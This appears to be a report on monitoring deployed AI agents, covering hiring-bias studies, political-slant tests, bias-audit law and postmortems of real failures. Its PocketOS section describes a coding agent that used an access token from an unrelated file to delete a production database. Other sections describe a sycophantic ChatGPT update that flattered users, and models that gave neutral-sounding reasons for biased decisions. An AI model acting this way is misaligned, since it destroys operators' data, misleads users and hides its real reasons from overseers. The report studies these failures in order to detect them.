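The prompts in both of these studies were short. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with similar prompts, instructed the models not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

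The models tested, among them GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old, so current models may have smaller gaps. But the result is a strong reason for the shop to test its agent with the full instructions it uses in production, since passing with a two-line prompt doesn't show that a model would pass with those instructions.

Karvonen and Marks found that the models justified biased decisions with neutral-sounding reasons, so reading the agent's explanations would not have exposed the problem. Each explanation might mention limited experience or a poor fit, and an LLM judge that read one application at a time would find nothing wrong.

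Deleting names isn't enough either, because membership of an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, could also change the decisions. Karvonen and Marks had more success with a method that finds the patterns in a model's internal states associated with race and gender and moves them to a neutral midpoint. It kept the gaps below 2.5 points, but a company can use it only on a model whose internals it can change.

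A model's bias can also differ between types of output. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five older models estimated a salary for each version, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. All five gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The recommended jobs differed much less, with management jobs recommended only slightly more often for men.

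Some of the salary gap came from wording, because the male versions contained phrases such as "technical lead" and the female ones phrases such as "people manager". When Keita and colleagues used identical phrases on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns alone still raised salary estimates for men in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior recruiter. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the full gap.

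Most of the later models in the test by Gao and colleagues invited women more often than men. The two tests used different models and résumés, so their results can't be combined directly, but an agent could plausibly favour women for interviews and men on pay. If the shop's agent does both jobs, the shop should test both outputs.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit set in India, makes a similar distinction between tasks. Given a clear job description, the four models it tested showed little or no average bias between groups. But when they invented names for candidates, they tended to leave out surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. A model that ignores names can still be bad at judging applicants. When the audit removed evidence of a required skill, automated testing, from applications for an engineering job, the fitted scores from two of the four models rose slightly.

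Another problem appears only when many employers use the same models. When companies have different prejudices, a person rejected by one may do well at another, but shared software could reject the same person everywhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) estimates from simulated job applications that the rate of such "systemic exclusion" would range from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. A single employer couldn't detect this from its own records. Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from one supplier, Workday, and that a US judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination.

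### Tests of agents that act

An agent has more opportunities to treat people unequally than a model that answers once. A hiring agent might search for more background information on some applicants, or give up sooner when their documents fail to load. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure bias in actions such as advancing an applicant, approving a loan or escalating a patient's case. They tested four models on profiles that were identical except for the name, which suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

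Their most useful result corrects their own method, which had mistaken what was mostly an effect of sample size for bias. An early draft compared the spread of scores across six names with the difference between two repeated runs, found a ratio of 2.4 and took it as evidence of substantial bias. But a model's score for the same application varies between runs. If that variation follows a bell curve, two scores will differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the highest and lowest of six will differ by 2.53, or about 2.25 times as much. Comparing six scores with two therefore accounts for nearly all of the 2.4 ratio.

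After the correction, Morla and colleagues found a consistent ordering of groups in only four of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. All four were in hiring, and names typical of white men scored lowest, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. Each group had only five names, so the effects of particular names could explain some of these differences.

Every decision in these tests came from a single model call, so they do not yet test complete agents. In one condition the model played two reviewers who debated the case, and in another it could ask for more information, but no tool ran and no information came back. The shop could check more of its agent's behavior by using its own traces to count the tool calls, retries and handoffs for each group of applicants. If the agent made three background searches for applicants in group A and one for those in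 group B, that difference would matter even if the invitation rates were equal.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) measures something else, namely how agents behave when they play members of a group. A model writes 20 personas for each group, and an agent with each persona chooses between two actions. The measure is the demographic parity difference:

DPD = highest group's rate of choosing an action − lowest group's rate

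Differences between groups also need a correction for chance. With 20 personas in each of six groups and a true rate of 50% in every group, the expected difference between the highest and lowest observed rates is about 28 percentage points. The *Atlas* therefore simulates groups with equal rates to judge which differences are significant. Its results could matter for an assistant that shops on a user's behalf, but they don't show how an agent would treat job applicants.

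### Question sets and real decisions

For years, developers measured bias mostly with sets of questions. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical question might describe a young man and an old man in a phone shop and ask which of them struggles with technology. If the text doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. Anthropic still used BBQ to test a new model in June 2026.

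A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model makes fair decisions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared three tasks and found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiation. Karvonen and Marks found a similar pattern in hiring, where models passed simple tests but failed more realistic ones. A stronger test would rank many models by benchmark score and check whether the ranking predicts disparities in their live decisions, but no one seems to have done this yet.

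Some newer tests are closer to real use. *HALF* (2025) groups 12 datasets by application and weights those where bias could do severe harm three times as heavily as those where the harm would be mild, such as general chat. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* tests whether the chatbot's answers change with the user's name, across two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and 66 tasks. This test of "first-person fairness" is the only bias evaluation OpenAI lists in the contents of its safety report on GPT-5.6. It is also the closest to what the shop needs for its refund agent, which sees each customer's name in the order record.

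### Political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and they define it differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each written from five positions between "liberal charged" and "conservative charged". An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
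- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without good reason

Older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), where a lower score means less bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal prompts drew the most biased answers.

OpenAI also applied the judge to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased. The estimate also depends on the share of biased answers the judge misses, which the announcement does not report.

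Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The test also records how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
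|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, so it may have favored its own answers, although it rated two competitors above itself. It agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed in only 85%. Anthropic presents this as a sign that models are more consistent than people, but models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the two judges disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed even though one answer only sounded neutral and didn't do what the user had asked.

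The comparison between companies is less reliable than it appears from the individual scores. Some models ran with their usual system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) and others without, and Anthropic found that these prompts can make a considerable difference. All the requests were single messages, and most were about US politics. An organisation whose agent discusses politics should reuse the paired method with its own instructions and local topics, and have people from different parties check some of the judge's scores.

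### Judges that rate people differently

An LLM judge can be biased even if the agent it scores is not. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models that score how well human call-centre staff handle customers. They took 3,000 real transcripts, changed a detail that should not affect the score, and asked each model the same yes-or-no questions about both versions. The details included the employee's name, signs of ethnicity or religion in their speech, politeness, and notes on past performance.

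On average, 5.4% to 13.0% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Information about past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. Cues in the employee's way of speaking also persistently changed verdicts. Telling the judges to be fair helped only modestly, and the more accurate judges were not necessarily more consistent.

A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so these figures don't show that the judges were harsher on any one group. The figures also combine the effects of identity and style, and some flips may be random. The three researchers work at Observe.AI, a company in this business, and the transcripts are not public. Still, the study covers real conversations, and it gives a good reason to withhold a person's record from a judge until it has scored their work.

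This is consistent with an earlier experiment, cited by Keita and colleagues, in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. If the shop's judge has a similar bias, its dashboard will show a gap that the refund agent didn't cause. The shop can check by rewriting 200 customer messages in standard English, keeping the agent's decisions the same, and comparing the judge's verdicts. The same test works for a filter that blocks toxic messages.

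### New York City's bias audits

Public evidence about bias in deployed hiring tools is scarce, even where the law requires it. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

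New York State's Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own agency had found one. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. This is a serious weakness because those are the employers inspectors most need to find. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has committed to most of the recommended changes.

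The audits that exist measure impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. They don't cover age, disability or dialect. Impact ratios are easy to calculate and compare, and a very low ratio in a large sample deserves investigation. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. In the warehouse example, it was 0.75 even though the agent rejected the same share of qualified applicants in both groups. It could also have been 1.00 if the agent had rejected a far larger share of qualified applicants in one group.

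An audit can also go out of date quickly. Gao and colleagues found that the size and direction of the gap differed between models from the same company, so an impact ratio measured before an update may not describe the agent applicants now face.

### Recording people's groups

To calculate selection rates, the shop needs to know each person's group, but the law may restrict collecting or using that information. EU data protection law prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, political opinions and health, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are not special categories, so the shop can monitor them more easily, though the ordinary rules on personal data still apply. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask credit applicants about their race, so the shop would find it difficult to monitor its credit agent for racial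 bias.

The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act widened an exception that allows the processing of special-category data to detect and correct bias. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that they took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the new Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring agent, may process this data when "strictly necessary" for that purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The provider must also restrict reuse of the special-category data, protect it with up-to-date security, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The amendments also extend the exception to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

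European data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the exception narrow, according to the National Law Review, and the final conditions are demanding. The shop can run a paired test with invented applications, so it probably couldn't justify collecting anyone's real ethnicity for that purpose. It has a better case for collecting ethnicity to measure live selection rates, because invented applications can't show what happened to real applicants. Since the data must be deleted, a periodic study is more suitable than a permanent "ethnicity" field in every trace. The shop could keep voluntary answers in a separate, restricted store, link them to decisions for the analysis, and publish only totals.

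### What to watch and what to test

Of the four measures, selection rates are the only one the shop can track continuously without much extra work, and only for groups it knows. The other three need labels or a planned test.

| Measure | What it needs | When to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Decisions and known groups | Continuously, with monthly totals |
| Error rates | Known groups and correct decisions | After people have labelled a random sample |
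| Effect of a name or dialect | Matched applications and a test copy of the agent | Before release and after each change of model or instructions |
| Political slant | Matched requests and a checked judge | Before release and after each change of model or instructions |

A change in selection rates is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias. If the shop advertises at a new college, the mix of applicants may change even though the agent hasn't. A paired test rules out that explanation because both versions of each application are otherwise identical. It also needs fewer cases. Suppose the agent invites 22% of applicants with one kind of name and 20% with the other, and changing the name flips 5% of decisions. About 1,000 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, compared with roughly 6,500 live applications in each group. But the paired test covers only the cues that someone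 thought to change, so the shop still needs to monitor selection rates.

Some vendors, including Splunk, advertise bias tracking. None of the bias studies described here independently validated a commercial monitoring product's score, so buyers should test such a score themselves. The shop could copy 1,000 past decisions, change 50 invitations for group B to rejections, and see whether the score moves by about the right amount. It could then change 50 decisions at random across both groups, which should barely change the score. A product that scores one reply at a time would probably fail the first test, because each rejection can look reasonable on its own.

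## What failures in deployed systems show

Accounts of real failures are the best evidence of which signals expose a fault in practice. Researchers who test a detector know where the errors are because they planted or labelled them, but operators of a live system don't. The most useful accounts are postmortems, in which an operator explains what went wrong and what it changed in response. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the servers that run its Claude models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also from Anthropic, covers changes to its coding agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to ChatGPT. Crane, the founder of a company whose database was deleted, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Abdelwahab, an employee of the hosting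 company, describes it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Failure | Dates | Share affected | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three server faults at Anthropic | 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Routing fault: 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Users |
| Sycophantic ChatGPT update | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Not given | Some of OpenAI's expert testers, before release |
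| Three changes to Claude Code | 4 March to 20 April 2026 | Not given | Users |
| Deleted database at PocketOS | 24 April 2026 | One company and the rental firms it serves | PocketOS, within ten minutes |

As far as these accounts show, no automated alarm found any of the problems first. But the accounts understate how well alarms work, because faults that alarms catch within minutes rarely lead to long public explanations. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one such fault at Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. An availability alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling partway, and an AI agent had written a diagnosis 14 minutes later. Unlike a wrong answer, a stalled response shows up in ordinary metrics.

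### Faults too small for the tests

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made this far more common. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so a question in English might get a reply containing Thai characters. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and could exclude the most likely next token.

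Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

When only 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the effect may also have been too small for a test to detect. Suppose a company runs 500 test tasks through its live service, the model normally completes 90% of them, and misrouting ruins half of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. At 0.8%, about four tasks are misrouted and fewer than two fail as a result. The score drops by 0.4 points, while chance alone can move it by about 2.6 points either way. At 16%, the score drops by seven points, which the test would probably detect if it ran at the right hour. Anthropic has since promised to run its evaluations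 continuously on production systems.

The share of requests affected by a fault also understates how many people it reaches. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If a fault hit 0.8% of messages at random, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of encountering it. The misrouting wasn't random, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more often than the average suggests. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. Customers using the same model on different platforms could therefore give Anthropic conflicting but accurate reports.

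The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related bug in December 2024, and its engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a flaw in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The flaw appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the same prompt could fail once and then work. If the shop had used an affected model, its engineers could have rerun a bad refund decision, got a good one and wrongly blamed ordinary randomness. Their trace would have included the model's name but no information about the batch.

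Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. Complaints submitted through the product therefore gave engineers examples to examine, which complaints on social media often did not. Anthropic says it will build tools for investigating such reports without weakening privacy.

Anthropic rolled back the two later faults between 2 and 12 September, replaced the approximate calculation with an exact one, and added a test for unexpected characters. The corrected routing reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September. On 17 September, 43 days after the routing fault began, the company marked the incident resolved on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), although the correction was still rolling out on Bedrock.

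### The same trouble in a coding agent

Seven months later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic could explain it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported their complaints on 14 April. Anthropic published its findings nine days later, tracing the complaints to three changes.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What tests had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
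| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | No problem in code reviews or automated tests |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | No decline over several weeks |

Anthropic cut reasoning effort deliberately, accepting a small loss of quality that its tests had measured in exchange for speed. Users disagreed with that tradeoff. Better measurement wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because the mistake was in deciding how much quality to give up.

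The system was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it do so on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic's staff missed the bug partly because they were using a version with an internal experiment that made it hard to reproduce. More of them will now use the public version. The bug also forced the system to process text again instead of reading it from a cache, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Unusual usage can therefore point to a fault in quality, provided someone checks whether the two are related.

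The instruction to be brief passed the tests that Anthropic ran before release. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company now runs a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions and plans to release risky changes more gradually.

Postmortems usually can't establish whether a different tool would have caught the fault, but Anthropic tested this by rerunning its automated reviewer on the code that contained the reasoning bug. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug, and a test on one known bug doesn't show how often the reviewer flags harmless code. Running the reviewer on several hundred past changes, most of them harmless, would show whether engineers could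 rely on its warnings.

The earlier faults were in the servers that run Anthropic's models. The new faults were in the product built around the models, and in 2026 the company could quickly confirm that the servers were working properly. It would therefore be too harsh to conclude that the improvements it promised in 2025 had failed. Better checks on one part of a system may simply mean that the next failures occur in another part.

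### A test that favoured the fault

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. It tried to please users, even by validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

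The update generally did well in evaluations on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The company had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it.

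The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test counted those ratings too, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well. The shop would have the same problem if it used customer ratings both to train its refund agent and to check it. An independent measure, such as how often refunds follow the policy, would reveal it.

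OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases.

The expert testers were right this time, but one case isn't enough to show how far to trust them. If testers feel uneasy about nearly every update, their unease does little to predict which ones will go wrong. OpenAI could estimate how well it predicts problems by recording testers' concerns before each release and comparing them with the results, including for updates that turn out well.

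### A deletion that the system allowed

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and, according to Crane, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a delete command to Railway, the hosting company. The volume contained the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

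The command was technically correct, and Railway's system treated it like the same command from any script with a valid token, just as the payment service in the refund example paid the sum it was told to pay. An alert one minute later would have been too late to stop it. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that this should not be possible and that the company had evaluations for it. Railway continuously tests its own AI assistant, but PocketOS's agent bypassed that assistant and called Railway's programming interface directly.

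The two accounts disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane writes that they all have full power, while Abdelwahab points out that Railway offers narrower ones but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because the narrower tokens mostly limit which projects a program can reach, whereas Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there, so that a token for managing web addresses couldn't delete data.

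The accounts also differ on the damage. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when his newest usable backup was three months old and his customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records. His account alone would lead a reader to think that three months of reservations were permanently lost, but Railway later recovered the database. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported on 30 April that both sides confirmed the recovery.

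Crane also quotes what he calls the agent's confession, in which it admits guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The record of the command is much better evidence. The model wrote its explanation afterwards, when asked, and models can give plausible reasons that have little to do with what influenced them, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring decisions.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions made through its API can now be undone for 48 hours, as deletions made on its dashboard already could. It is unusually easy to judge whether this change would have helped, because PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion whatever the agent's reasons for it. The shop could apply the same idea by holding large refunds for a day, which would give a reviewer or an LLM judge time to flag a problem.

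### How long a quiet fault can last

Large companies have many users who can report faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* covers a personal assistant with only one operator, in which faults went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Faults in the code tended to surface quickly. The faults that lasted longest were in places that no test covered, such as the settings of the computer that ran the assistant.

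In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk kept failing because the operating system denied access. The same restriction blocked some of the tools the operator used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. In another case, 67 automated checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. In both cases, a check that wasn't working appeared to have found no problem, as when a judge times out on 50 refunds and the dashboard shows no errors. A team can guard against this by periodically planting a known fault and confirming that the check reports it.

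One of the incidents also shows how an ordinary bug can cause a hallucination. A malformed character cut a request short, and the server returned an error message. A logging mistake then put error messages like this one into the data that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. The most important fix was a single instruction that kept error messages out of the data.

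The operator later reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the existing automated audit could have done. The audit would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. With the checks added after each incident, it would have at least partly blocked a repeat of 13. The operator made these judgments without outside reviewers, and a repeat is much easier to anticipate than a new fault. Even so, the result is a good reason to turn every incident into a permanent test, though it also suggests that such tests are unlikely to find new kinds of failure.

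### What a count of failures measures

Four of that system's 22 incidents, or 18%, involved fabrication. ChatSee's *AI Runtime Feedback for Enterprise AI Systems* cites a lower share from the company's *State of Enterprise AI Failures 2026*, in which hallucination accounts for under 10% of more than 10,000 failures across more than ten industries.

The share of hallucinations depends heavily on how people label each failure. The false story about Hugging Face could count as a hallucination, which is what the user received, or as a logging fault, which is what caused it. The $129 refund could count as a hallucination, a policy violation or a wrong decision. ChatSee's categories include delayed escalation, skipped steps, a drifting tone and malformed data. If a collection of 10,000 failures contains 900 hallucinations, their share is 9%. Adding 5,000 formatting errors would reduce it to 6%,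 although the number of hallucinations would stay the same.

Some failures are also easier to detect than others. A few lines of code can find nearly every malformed record, while hallucination detectors miss many errors. Suppose 2,000 hallucinations and 8,000 other failures occur, and monitoring catches 40% of the hallucinations and 95% of the rest. Hallucinations would then make up 800 of the 8,400 detected failures, or 9.5%, although their true share is 20%. ChatSee describes its figure as a share of "observed" failures, which may differ from the share of all failures.

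ChatSee sells a platform that monitors agents for many kinds of misbehaviour, so it benefits if customers believe that most failures are not hallucinations. It advertises an "independent" review of its findings by the research firm TAG, but TAG also wrote a report on ChatSee's platform. The general claim may still be right. None of the failures at Anthropic, OpenAI or PocketOS consisted mainly of false statements. But the most common failures aren't necessarily the most harmful, and a shop whose agent gives wrong information about refunds still needs hallucination checks, even if other companies have more trouble with formatting.

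Public incident databases have no product to sell, but they depend on press coverage. The page for *Railway API* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April. One press report it collected, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives the date as Friday 25 April, although 25 April was a Saturday. The AI-written summary in a similar collection, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30 hours were how long Crane had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible, and Railway later recovered the data.

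Such mistakes are fairly small, and readers can correct them by checking the first-hand accounts. The bigger limitation is that the databases record publicised events, while ChatSee counts failures inside companies' systems. One dramatic deletion gets an entry and several press reports, but 10,000 wrong refunds of $129 might get neither. The databases are useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but not for checking ChatSee's percentage. Operators' reports are selective too, because a company that publishes a failure risks its reputation, as attendees at NIST's workshops pointed out.

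### Errors that nobody reports

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how many errors pass without complaint. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and found a failure in 62,557. In 12% of those, the user visibly reacted, for example by complaining or correcting the model. In 79% the user gave no sign of a problem, and the other 9% were mixed.

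The 79% figure probably overstates the share of failures that would pass without a visible reaction from users of a deployed agent. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer. A person who leaves after one reply may be disappointed or may have got what they wanted. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures without a visible reaction was 50%.

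The labels are also uncertain. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed more closely when they classified short summaries of each conversation's features than when they read the conversation itself (kappa of 0.84 versus 0.62). Potts and Sudhof therefore used the summaries, which makes the labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models have the same problem by having four of them answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. These models failed much less often. Most of their failures were still invisible, but that means little because no user read the new answers. Both researchers also work for Bigspin AI, which, like ChatSee, has an interest in the subject.

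Even the lower figure matters for a shop that relies on complaints to find failures. If 30 customers complain about wrong answers in a month and half of all failures produce a complaint, there were about 60 failures. If only 12% do, there were about 250. The shop could estimate which number is closer by checking a random sample of replies to customers who didn't complain.

A rise in reported incidents may only mean that a company has started looking for them. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by the vendor Sinch in which companies with the most mature controls had withdrawn agents more often than the rest.

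Bias is probably the most under-reported problem. None of the failures that Anthropic, OpenAI and PocketOS described involved unequal treatment of groups, but that is only weak evidence that bias is rare, because it is hard for the people affected to detect. A user can see Thai characters in an English reply, and a company soon notices that its database is missing, but a rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection, not how others were treated. Applicants can raise the issue together, as in the pending claims against Workday, but an operator that waits for such a claim may have been making biased decisions for years.
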